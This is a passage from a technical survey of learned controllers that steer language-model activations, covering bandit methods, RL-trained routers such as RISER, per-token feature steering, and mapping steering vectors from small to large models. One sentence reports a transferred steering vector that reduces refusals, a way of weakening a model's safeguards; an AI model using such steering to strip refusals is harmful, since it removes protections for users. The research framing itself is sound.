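The comparison with fixed settings is incomplete too. TACT's code was not public, so Luan and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and the best settings for the original may not be best for their copy. They also didn't report how each of the eight arms performs alone on the full benchmarks, so the regret on real tasks is unknown.

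### When one intervention changes the next turn

The proofs assume that every arm's reward at every turn, the hints and the length of each task are fixed in advance, independently of the algorithm's random draws, but in a real coding task they aren't. A cap that makes the agent stop investigating at turn 5 changes which file it edits at turn 6 and what the tests return at turn 7. An arm's reward at turn 40 depends on everything the agent did before. Steering also changes task length. Sui and colleagues found that TACT cut the number of steps needed to solve a task by up to 26%.

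The assumption can fail in a two-turn task. The agent should investigate at the first turn, which loose steering allows, and act at the second, which tight steering encourages. Suppose the task succeeds with loose steering followed by tight steering, but fails if the steering is the same at both turns. If turn rewards are fixed and can't be negative, loose steering must earn 0 at the first turn, because using it at both turns fails, and tight steering must earn 0 at the second for the same reason. Loose steering followed by tight steering would then earn a total of 0 even though it succeeds, so no set of fixed turn rewards fits this task.

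The algorithm could not learn the successful sequence either. Step 4 uses a task's result to update an arm's score only if the agent used that arm throughout the task, so a task with a switch in the middle adds only hints. Hints might produce the right switch by luck, but success would not make that switch more likely next time.

Using EXP3 to choose one arm per task avoids most of this problem. Each task's result then comes from a single policy, even if its early interventions affect later turns. The proof only requires that earlier tasks don't influence later ones, which is true of separate benchmark tasks but might not be true when an agent keeps working in the same code repository.

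*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes a general trade-off. Bandits are simpler and need less computation than full reinforcement learning because they rely on immediate feedback and ignore how one action changes the situation for the next.

### Learning from every action

*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit with much richer feedback. Its controller reads a frozen agent's activations without changing them, and takes over the agent's choice of which tool to call next, such as a search or a calculator.

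To score each possible next token, a language model multiplies its last-layer activation u by a fixed list of weights for that token. If the only options are the available tools, the score for tool a is wₐᵀu, which has the same form as LinUCB's predicted reward. OLIVIA replaces the fixed weights wₐ with learned ones, adds the uncertainty bonus and picks the tool with the highest total. The learned weights start from the model's representation of the tool's name, so the first choices aren't random. After each call, the reward is 1 if the tool is on the benchmark's list of correct tools and hasn't already been matched, and 0 otherwise.

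Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on four benchmarks. They measured F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that the agent chose. OLIVIA beat the ordinary agent in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, for example by 0.585 to 0.520 for Qwen on ToolBench and by 0.352 to 0.281 for Mistral on BFCL. It also beat CLIN, a method that keeps written notes on past tasks, in seven of the eight. A simpler bandit scored below the ordinary agent every time. Its scores were identical for both models, which suggests it didn't use their activations.

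In an experiment on artificial data, the controller chose the best action 98.0% of the time when it received a reward after every step, but 36.2% of the time when it received only a final reward. Luan and colleagues' controller gets only a final reward, although its hints partly make up for the missing feedback.

OLIVIA's feedback is harder to get outside a benchmark because nobody has a list of the correct tools for each task. The controller also isn't especially small. For Mistral-7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the table A has 16.8 million numbers for each tool.

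Yu and colleagues recognize that each action changes the activations and rewards that follow. LinUCB uses the current activation to choose each action, so it can adapt to a new situation once the agent reaches it. But it doesn't credit earlier actions for leading to that situation. If a tool brought no immediate reward but made every later call succeed, its predicted reward would be low, and OLIVIA would stop choosing it as the tool's uncertainty bonus shrank.

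## Training the controller by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can credit an early intervention for a success that comes much later, which OLIVIA's bandit can't do. The controller is the learner, and its environment includes the frozen target model, the question, and the grader. The controller observes a state, such as the target's activations, and takes an action, such as setting six strengths. The target's remaining layers turn the altered activations into text, and the grader scores the text to produce a reward.

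Reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the target writes, whereas HyperSteer's training needs example answers. Reinforcement learning therefore suits goals with many good answers, such as writing a working program. But a score carries much less information than the gradients HyperSteer learns from, so training takes many attempts.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods make the controller's choices partly random, then raise the probability of choices that turned out better than expected. The update direction is

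∇J = average of A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the controller's parameters. The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward in that state. The formula does not differentiate the reward, so a right-or-wrong grade can serve as the reward.

One way to get a baseline is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. It answers the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which credits the method to Shao and colleagues, gives the advantage of answer i as

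Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a controller has one switch, which adds a vector that makes the target calculate more carefully, and turns it on with probability 0.3. The target attempts one question eight times. The switch is on in three attempts, two of which give the correct answer, and the other six attempts are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

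The derivative of the log probability with respect to the switch's log odds is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the switch is on and −0.3 when it is off. The average update is therefore

(2 × 1.73 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.58 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.58 × 0.3) / 8 = 0.36

A step of that size raises the log odds from −0.85 to −0.49 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.38. The two successes raise the probability more than the one failure with the switch on lowers it.

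GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and a clipping rule removes any gain from moving that ratio beyond 1 ± ε. If ε is 0.2, the two successes no longer raise the probability once it passes 0.36, which is 1.2 times its old value of 0.3.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, each has an advantage of zero. When the target solves a question 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size and reward diversity among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more answers per prompt than older methods. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. In a group of eight, a single right answer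 has an advantage of 2.65, while each of four right answers has an advantage of 1.

### RISER: one decision per question

RISER learns how to mix six steering vectors. To make the vectors, Ye and colleagues gave the target model 500 exam questions from MMLU, each with two prompts. One asked for proof-level rigour and the other for a plausible answer on "autopilot". Claude 3.5 Sonnet filtered out pairs that didn't show this contrast. The researchers then clustered the activation differences into six groups, averaged each group and scaled the averages to length 1. They named the vectors numerical calculation, logical reasoning, ethical alignment, reading comprehension, scientific analysis and domain knowledge. The average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors is below 0.1, so they barely interfere.

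The controller, which Ye and colleagues call a router, has about 5 million parameters, less than 0.1% as many as the target. It reads one activation, at the last token of the question and at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each vector i it outputs a selection probability pᵢ and a strength αᵢ between 0 and 2. The steered activation is

h′ = h + Σ wᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 if pᵢ > 0.7 and wᵢ = 0 otherwise

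The router can leave a vector out, but it can't steer against one, because no strength is negative. The router runs once per question, and RISER adds the same shift at every token of the answer.

RISER makes one decision and receives one reward per question, so its problem is a contextual bandit. RISER has two advantages over LinUCB: its policy is a neural network, and it can attempt each question eight times during training, whereas a bandit that learns during deployment gets only one attempt at each case.

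Training starts with a supervised warm-up on 200 more MMLU questions. For each question, Ye and colleagues tested the vectors separately, kept the best two and tried every combination of their strengths in steps of 0.1, 441 in all. They used the setting that produced the correct answer with the highest confidence as the label. They then trained the router with GRPO on 70% of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

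A penalty discourages the router from changing the target's output more than necessary. It is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities of the next token y, averaged over the answer:

D = Σ π_steered(y) · log [π_steered(y) / π_unsteered(y)]

In the earlier two-word example, steering raised the probability of "Sorry" from about 5% to 73%, which gives D = 1.66. RISER multiplies D by 0.001, so the penalty for even this drastic change is less than 0.002, while advantages are typically around 1. This light penalty applies only to text written in answer to exam questions.

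Ye and colleagues treat the target as more than an environment. During training, they replace each on-off switch with a random number between 0 and 1, which gradients can pass through. This and the token-by-token penalty suggest that their gradients run back through the target's upper layers, although only the router's weights change.

### How much RISER gains

The table shows accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The static vector is a single mean-difference vector at the best of several strengths.

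| Test | No steering | Step-by-step prompt | Static vector | RISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 46.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.8 | 85.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.0 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, held-out questions | 44.1 | 44.0 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 63.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| Ethics | 48.6 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
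| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.4 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

The gain on GPQA is the most interesting, because a step-by-step prompt barely helped there. The router trained only on rewards from MMLU-Pro, so the improvements on the other six tests show that what it learned carries over to new kinds of question. The benefit shrinks as the target model gets larger. On the two mathematics tests, it averages 6.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 5.2 for the 14-billion and 4.3 for the 32-billion, each with its own router.

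A static vector beat RISER on Ethics by 0.6 points on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and by 0.4 points on Llama-3-8B. Ye and colleagues suggest that ethics questions all need much the same steering, so a router has little to adapt to.

RISER's answers were also much shorter than those from step-by-step prompting, averaging 1,392 tokens on MATH and 3,056 on GPQA, compared with 4,033 and 6,195. The paper compares token counts with step-by-step prompting and LoRA but not with the unsteered model without that prompt, so the answers may be shorter because the prompt was left out rather than because of the steering.

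Two comparisons with fine-tuning appear to favour RISER, but both need caution. In the first, Ye and colleagues trained all the target's weights with GRPO on an equivalent computing budget, which raised its score only to 47.6 on MATH and 34.6 on GPQA. Full training may have stopped too early on such a small budget, so the result supports RISER as a use of limited computing but doesn't show that it beats a full-length run. In the second, LoRA trained about 160 million parameters on worked solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. It needed 3,853 tokens per answer on MATH, as one would expect after training on long solutions. Its reported accuracy equals RISER's to the last decimal on four of the seven tests, and equals that of the step-by-step prompt on the other three. Separately trained systems rarely tie so exactly, so someone should check those figures before relying on them.

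### What the reinforcement learning added

Removing parts of RISER shows where the gains on Qwen2.5-7B come from:

| Version | MATH | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.8 | 31.0 | 56.4 |
| Router after the warm-up only | 49.4 | 31.2 | 54.6 |
| Full training, strongest vector only | 51.6 | 33.5 | 60.2 |
| Full training, all six vectors | 53.3 | 36.8 | 59.8 |
| Full training, steering at layer 5 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 55.0 |
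| Full training, steering at layer 28 | 49.0 | 32.0 | 56.1 |

The warm-up alone accounted for 2.6 points of the 6.5-point gain on MATH and almost nothing on GPQA. On TruthfulQA, the target scored 54.6 after the warm-up alone, compared with 56.4 without steering. The labels may be the cause, since the best of 441 settings on a single question can easily be best by luck. In reinforcement learning, the router is scored on thousands of questions, so the effect of luck averages out.

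A warm start can matter a great deal. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that sets steering strengths inside a robot-control model. When the policy first copied a standard engineering feedback rule, the robot completed 75% of its tasks. When training began from random settings, it completed 65%, fewer than it did without steering. Ye and colleagues didn't test RISER without its warm-up.

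Mixing vectors helped on MATH and GPQA but not on TruthfulQA, where the single strongest vector did slightly better. Six vectors seem about right. Averaged over GSM8K, GPQA and TruthfulQA, accuracy was 57.6% with four clusters, 60.6% with six, 60.5% with eight and 60.0% with twelve. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline after six to near-duplicate vectors, which a router can't easily learn to tell apart from right-or-wrong rewards alone. Adding a seventh vector for writing code, with 200 more labelled examples, raised the HumanEval score from 56.3% to 59.9%, which means it solved about six more of the 164 programming problems.

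The router's average settings on each test fit the vectors' names. It sets numerical calculation to 1.42 on MATH and ethical alignment to 1.37 on Ethics. On GPQA it sets scientific analysis to 1.24 and three other vectors to between 0.65 and 0.72. A program that recognised the type of test and applied one fixed mixture to all its questions could produce the same averages, and the experiments don't show how much the router gains from reading each question. Han and colleagues' search finds such a fixed mixture, so running it with RISER's six vectors would measure that gain.

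### Choosing one feature per token

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller that acts at every token. Their main target is Gemma-2-2B, and the directions come from an SAE with about 16,000 features. The parts of the problem are:

- The state is the residual stream at one layer for the current token.
- The action is the choice of one SAE feature j. The program adds that feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a fixed strength c, to the residual stream.
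- The reward arrives at the end of the answer. For most tests it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, a separate classifier scores whether the target refused.

Each choice can change the next token and therefore the next state, so this is a sequential decision problem. A critic predicts the final reward from the state at each token, and the advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 at some token, the choice made there has an advantage of 0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure. Training uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO takes its clipping rule.

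With so many features, a policy can settle on a few early and stop exploring. Cho and colleagues therefore limit which features it may choose. For each answer, the policy starts with a small set, such as frequently active features, and any feature that becomes active in the target as it writes joins the set for later tokens. If the set starts as {A, B} and the first token activates C, the policy can choose A, B or C at the second token.

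The large menu requires a larger controller, which adds 3.3% to 3.8% to the target model's parameter count, compared with less than 0.1% for RISER. This larger controller also needs a separate training run for each task.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.1 | 55.4 | +3.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.3 | 30.5 | +0.2 |
| Bias questions, ambiguous | 60.2 | 65.9 | +5.7 |
| Bias questions, unambiguous | 84.4 | 84.9 | +0.5 |
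| SimpleQA (short facts) | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | 54.6 | 55.7 | +1.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 41.5 | 49.1 | +7.7 |
| XSTest (answering harmless requests) | 86.4 | 87.6 | +1.3 |

Most of the MMLU gain comes from answer format. Forcing the unsteered model to answer with one of the letters A to D raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and the controller reached 55.55% in the same comparison. The HarmBench gain is doubtful because the classifier that supplied the reward also graded the final test, and because the unsteered score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9 points, which is larger than the gain. An untrained rule that always amplifies the most active feature scored 48.0%. The clearest evidence of learning comes from the ambiguous bias questions, where the controller scored 65.9% and neither that rule nor random choices beat the unsteered model.

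Cho and colleagues value the record of interventions more than the accuracy. For every token, the record lists the feature chosen, the layer and the critic's prediction. Researchers can search it for branch points, where two answers begin with the same words but the policy picks different features and only one answer ends up correct. On GSM8K, policies trained at layer 10 tended to choose features for notation and surface wording, while those trained at layer 20 chose features related to planning. However, Cho and colleagues found that a feature's name predicts little about its effect.

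The single-feature rule makes the log readable but weakens the steering. A version that acts on many layers at once reached 87.1% on HarmBench, 38 points more than the single-feature version, but its log no longer ties each effect to one feature. The trained policy is also brittle. Three methods of varying the steering strength from token to token, applied after training, each cut GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to about 41%, because the policy had learned its choices for one fixed strength. Applying the MMLU policy to GSM8K lowered accuracy by 10.3 points compared with no steering, whereas the GSM8K policy left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. RISER's router was much safer to transfer between tasks.

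### Learning when to stop

*Learning to Ponder* (He and Tang, 2025) describes FR-Ponder, which uses a single vector, the activation for "think step-by-step" minus the activation for a direct answer. Before each token, a small network reads the current activation and outputs a probability of continuing. If the probability is above 0.2, the program adds the vector to the activation and runs the network again. Otherwise, the target model generates the token.

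The k-th addition, counting from zero, has strength α₀e^(−βk), so later steps are smaller. With α₀ = 1 and β = 0.5, the strengths are 1, 0.61, 0.37 and so on, and their total approaches about 2.54. Every step adds the same vector when the layer is fixed, so "pondering" for longer means choosing a larger total strength. He and Tang train the network with GRPO, using a reward that adds scores for accuracy, completeness and quality and subtracts penalties for computation and repetition.

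With a step-by-step prompt, the controller raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 85% to 87% on GSM8K and from 51% to 54% on MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH. The average answer length fell from 452 to 308 tokens on GSM8K and from 500 to 422 on MATH-500. But He and Tang cut off every answer at 500 tokens, so the unsteered model's average of 500 on MATH-500 means that it hit the limit every time. A controller that only shortened answers would therefore raise accuracy by letting more of them finish.

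The reductions in computation that He and Tang report for FR-Ponder can't be right as a like-for-like comparison. On the smallest Qwen model, they report almost 7,000 times fewer operations on GSM8K but only 36% fewer tokens, although the same frozen model has to run for each token. They also say the controller has at most 1 million parameters, but the layer widths they list imply about 2.4 million for Llama-3-8B. When Ye and colleagues tested FR-Ponder on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 49.2 on MATH and 33.0 on GPQA, better than no steering but worse than RISER.

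### Learning a value instead of a policy

A controller can also learn only how promising each state is and compute the intervention from that. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Steering*, collect a reasoning model's attempts at problems and label each attempt by whether its final answer was correct. A small transformer learns to predict that label from the activations, which an SAE first compresses to ten numbers, z. While the target works on a new problem, the program repeatedly moves z in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of success R:

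z ← z + α · ∇R(z) / ‖∇R(z)‖

The program then adds the total change in z, multiplied by the SAE's decoder directions, to the target's activation. The result has the form h + Va, where V contains ten directions and a contains their strengths, which the program recomputes at each steered token.

The program steers only if R is below a threshold or if the target was unsure of the previous token. This gate left 72% of tokens unsteered. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Open-Reasoner-7B solved 20 without steering, 18 when the program steered every token and 24 with the gate. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8% on MATH-500 and from 32.3% to 39.4% on the hardest GPQA questions. Showing the model five worked examples did nearly as well on those GPQA questions (38.4%) and better on AMC23 (26 problems solved).

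In a comparison of 398 pairs of answers, steering corrected 17.3% (about 69) and made 7.8% (about 31) wrong. The difference is too large to be chance, but steering still introduced nearly one new error for every two it fixed. Steered answers took 1.35 times as long to produce.

R is not trained on the effects of interventions. It learns which states tend to precede correct answers, and a state may do so because the problem is easy. Following the gradient could then make a hard problem's activations resemble those of an easy problem without improving the solution. Long moves are riskier because they take z away from the states R was trained on. On the AIME 2024 problems, accuracy peaked at moderate step sizes and then fell. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does learn from the effects of interventions, since its reward comes from answers the target wrote while steered.

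### Training the vectors with no controller

All these systems learn how to use directions prepared in advance. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) trains the directions themselves. The method adds one vector after every layer, the same for all questions and tokens, and trains only those vectors, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 32 vectors with about 131,000 parameters in total, roughly a fortieth as many as in RISER's router.

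| Model | Test | Before | Vectors only | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
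| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

Each model's training and test data came from the same dataset. The vectors scored within 7 points of full training in all eight cases and beat it in one. Constant vectors are therefore a strong baseline, and a controller is worth its added complexity only if it outperforms constant vectors trained on the same rewards. Nobody seems to have run that comparison for RISER. Cho and colleagues concede that reasoning vectors trained this way can match or exceed their controller's accuracy with less compute, and they justify the controller by the log it produces.

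Unlike RISER's router, constant vectors have no named directions and can't be turned off for questions where steering would do harm. Training them also requires passing gradients through the target model.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show why rewards can find a direction that contrasting examples miss. They trained small networks to cross a grid by either of two routes, then tried to make them prefer the upper one. A mean-difference vector left the upper route's probability at 41%, compared with 43% for no steering. At the fork, a network that is about to go up has the same activations as one about to go down, because it has seen the same thing, so the difference there is zero. Any contrast comes from later squares and describes where the network has been. Poupart and colleagues instead average the policy gradient at the activation h:

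v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here o is what the network observes, a is the move it made, G is the reward that followed and b is a baseline. The gradients for "up" and "down" differ even when h is identical. This vector raised the probability of the upper route to 82%. Two answers that a language model samples from one prompt have matching activations until the first word that differs, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

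They also derive the strength from a limit ε on the KL divergence:

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

The matrix F measures how sensitive the network's choices are to changes in the activation. With a limit of 0.1 on the divergence, the measured value was 0.097. A strength defined this way means the same thing in any model, whereas language-model papers use incompatible scales. However, the formula relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes.

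### New ability or better use of old ability

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning skills the model already has. Their argument is partly circular because it assumes that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. A better argument is that a constant vector contains no information about the particular question, so the steps of each solution must come from the target's own weights. A similar argument applies to RISER. Its six strengths, with 21 possible values each, can carry at most 26 bits per question, which is enough to indicate one of ten multiple-choice options but far too little to encode the solution to a mathematics problem.

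Some of the gain comes without any improvement in reasoning. Sinii and colleagues' grader accepts an answer only inside a particular formatting command, which probably explains why Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on school arithmetic before training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap to full training, mainly by making the answer more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, produced a gain of 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Opening with "To" presumably starts the model on a worked solution, which it could already write.

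Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* that their steering cannot make a robot controller produce a motion that had zero probability, because it multiplies the probability of each possible motion by a finite number. Steering towards the right object still raised success on one set of difficult tasks from 5.3% to 20.6%. The proof is less relevant to language models, because they give every token some probability and could in principle write any text. For them, the question is how unlikely a correct solution was before steering.

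With GRPO, the controller learns nothing from a question on which all eight attempts fail, so training mostly strengthens what the target model already does occasionally. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that RISER's performance is bounded by the quality of the base model's training.

A direct test would be to sample the unsteered target hundreds of times on the questions that steering fixes. The closest result for RISER is a majority vote over five step-by-step answers from the unsteered model. The vote scored 52.1 on MATH, against 53.3 for RISER, but only 33.2 on GPQA, against 36.8. The vote can get a question wrong even when two of the five answers are right, because the other three may agree on a wrong one. The gap on GPQA could therefore consist of questions that the unsteered model sometimes answers correctly.

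## Moving directions and controllers from small models to larger ones

Reinforcement learning takes more compute as the target model grows. To train RISER's router, for example, the frozen target model has to generate eight attempts at each question. Training a controller on a model with 2 billion parameters would avoid most of that compute if the controller could then steer one with 200 billion. A smaller model may also supply examples that a larger one rarely produces. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) look for directions behind harmful tool calls and note that well-aligned models may make too few such calls to estimate a direction.

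### Why a raw vector doesn't fit

A steering vector from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584, so the two can't be added. Models also differ in depth. Layer 20 is about 70% of the way through the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B but only about 20% of the way through the 94-layer Qwen3-235B.

Even models with the same number of dimensions can represent a concept in different directions, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six basic emotions from models that read both images and text. Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have the same number of dimensions, but their vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity near zero, so adding one model's happiness vector to the other would be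 much like adding a random vector.

### Fitting a map between two models

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same text, record their activations at the same tokens, and learn to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. An affine map does this with a table of weights A and an offset p:

h_large ≈ A · h_small + p

Ridge regression chooses A and p to minimize

Σ ‖A · h_small + p − h_large‖² + λ‖A‖²

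The second term, scaled by λ, discourages large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. For the two Gemma models, A has about 8.3 million entries, more than RISER's router has, but the same map works for any number of steering vectors.

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels when the map is applied to both sides:

(A · h⁺ + p) − (A · h⁻ + p) = A(h⁺ − h⁻) = Av

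Suppose the small model's activations have two dimensions and the large model's have three. Let the rows of A be (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and let the offset be p = (5, 0, 0). The vector v = (1, −1) becomes Av = (1, −2, 0). Adding the offset by mistake would give (6, −2, 0), whose cosine similarity to the correct vector is 0.71.

The map can also change how vectors interfere. In the small model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but the map turns them into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.32. Strengths that kept two concepts separate in the small model may therefore mix them in the large one.

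A more basic limit is that mapped vectors can span at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. If the larger model represents a concept only in the remaining dimensions, no mapped vector can express it. Bonás and colleagues restrict the map further to the 256 directions along which each model's activations vary most. This discards any part of a steering vector outside those directions, and rescaling the result to length 1 then hides how much was lost.

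### From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map of this kind exists between any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They reason that such models learn the same underlying features but project them differently into their activation spaces. They tested one pair, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and fitted each map on 10 million tokens.

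One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map between the two models' SAE dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, and describe the total error, about 114, as small. The squared error is about 13,000. If every direction in the smaller model's dictionary has length 1, as is standard, the squared lengths add up to 16,384, so the map explains about 21% of the total. Fitting pure noise with the same number of inputs would explain about 22%. The features of separately trained SAEs are in unrelated orders, which would explain a chance-level result. Their random matrices left a much larger error, but perhaps only because those matrices contained larger numbers.

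The steering tests are better evidence. Vectors mapped from the smaller model made the larger one write in capital letters, mention dogs or switch to French. A mapped vector that reduces refusals had about the same effect as one built in the larger model, although the test used only 15 samples at each steering strength. The maps connect layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, so the layers evidently don't have to be at similar relative depths.

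Bello and colleagues also compared mapped and native vectors on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they measured how strongly the steered 9-billion-parameter model preferred one answer. The correlation between preferences under the two vectors ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 and averaged 0.88. But both vectors steer the same model on the same questions, so the preferences would be perfectly correlated if neither vector had any effect. Testing a mapped random vector would show how much of the 0.88 comes from steering, but they don't report one for these questions.

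### One direction in models up to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran that control and tested a much larger gap in model size. The direction comes from Qwen3-1.7B and is meant to shorten reasoning by discouraging paragraphs that begin with doubts such as "Wait".

Vitenko built the steering direction with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into a written description and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. At 35 points in one solution, each just before the model expressed self-doubt, he replaced the last paragraph of the description with a prediction that the derivation would continue. He then rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions and took the difference. The steering direction is the average of the 35 differences. During reasoning, the program adds this direction only at paragraph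 breaks, scaled to α times the length of the current activation.

For each larger model, Vitenko fitted a ridge map on about 46,700 token positions, taken from web pages and reasoning traces, and applied the direction at the same relative depth. He tested it on 400 questions from MATH and 128 harder competition problems:

| Model | Layer | α | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Tokens saved, competitions | Accuracy, competitions |
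|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings on MATH are similar partly because Vitenko used separate development questions to choose each larger model's strength, bringing its savings as close as possible to the small model's within limits on lost accuracy. The strength did not carry over with the direction. Even relative to the activation's length, the best strength for the largest model was twice that for the two middle ones.

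The direction itself clearly mattered, since random directions sent through the same maps made answers 3.5% to 7.2% longer. Vitenko also built a standard mean-difference vector by comparing activations before doubtful paragraphs with those before ordinary ones. On Qwen3-8B, this vector reduced token use by 26.7% when built from that model's own activations and by 22.0% when mapped from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. This comparison is the most direct measure of how much of the effect is lost in transfer, and it suggests that about four-fifths survived.

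The harm also carried over to the larger models. They solve 98% to 99% of the MATH questions without steering, so that test can hardly detect damage to their reasoning. On the competition problems, the direction lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 7 points, probably because some of the doubts it removes lead a model to correct real mistakes.

### The reading tool carries over less well

Training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko also tested whether the small model's autoencoder could describe activations from larger models. One map brings the larger model's activation into the small model's space, where the autoencoder describes and rebuilds it. A second map takes the rebuilt activation back to the larger model's space.

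The score is the share of variance explained, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoder scored 0.632 on its own model, 0.334 on Qwen3-8B and 0.386 on Qwen3-30B. Sending activations through the two maps without turning them into text gave scores of 0.584 and 0.686, respectively, so most of the loss occurs in the written description.

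In another comparison, which matters more for oversight, Vitenko gave the autoencoder the *small* model's activations on the same text and mapped the result into the larger model's space. This scored 0.318 and 0.374, almost as high as using the larger model's own activations. Most of what the tool recovered about the larger model could therefore be predicted from the small model's activations.

He then looked at points where the two models differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt. If the descriptions captured what was distinctive about the larger model, they should differ in the same way, but the rank correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19. Measuring the mapped activation along the steering direction, without using any text, gave correlations of 0.38 for Qwen3-8B and 0.17 for Qwen3-30B. A controller that relied on these descriptions would get a good deal of information about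 the text but little about the larger model's next step.

### Drawing on several layers at once

All these maps pair one layer of the smaller model with one layer of the larger, although the two models may develop the same information over different numbers of layers. Bello and colleagues sketch an alternative in which every layer of the larger model draws on all layers of the smaller one, with a separate table of weights for each pair of layers. For their two Gemma models, this would take about 9 billion weights, as many as the larger model has.

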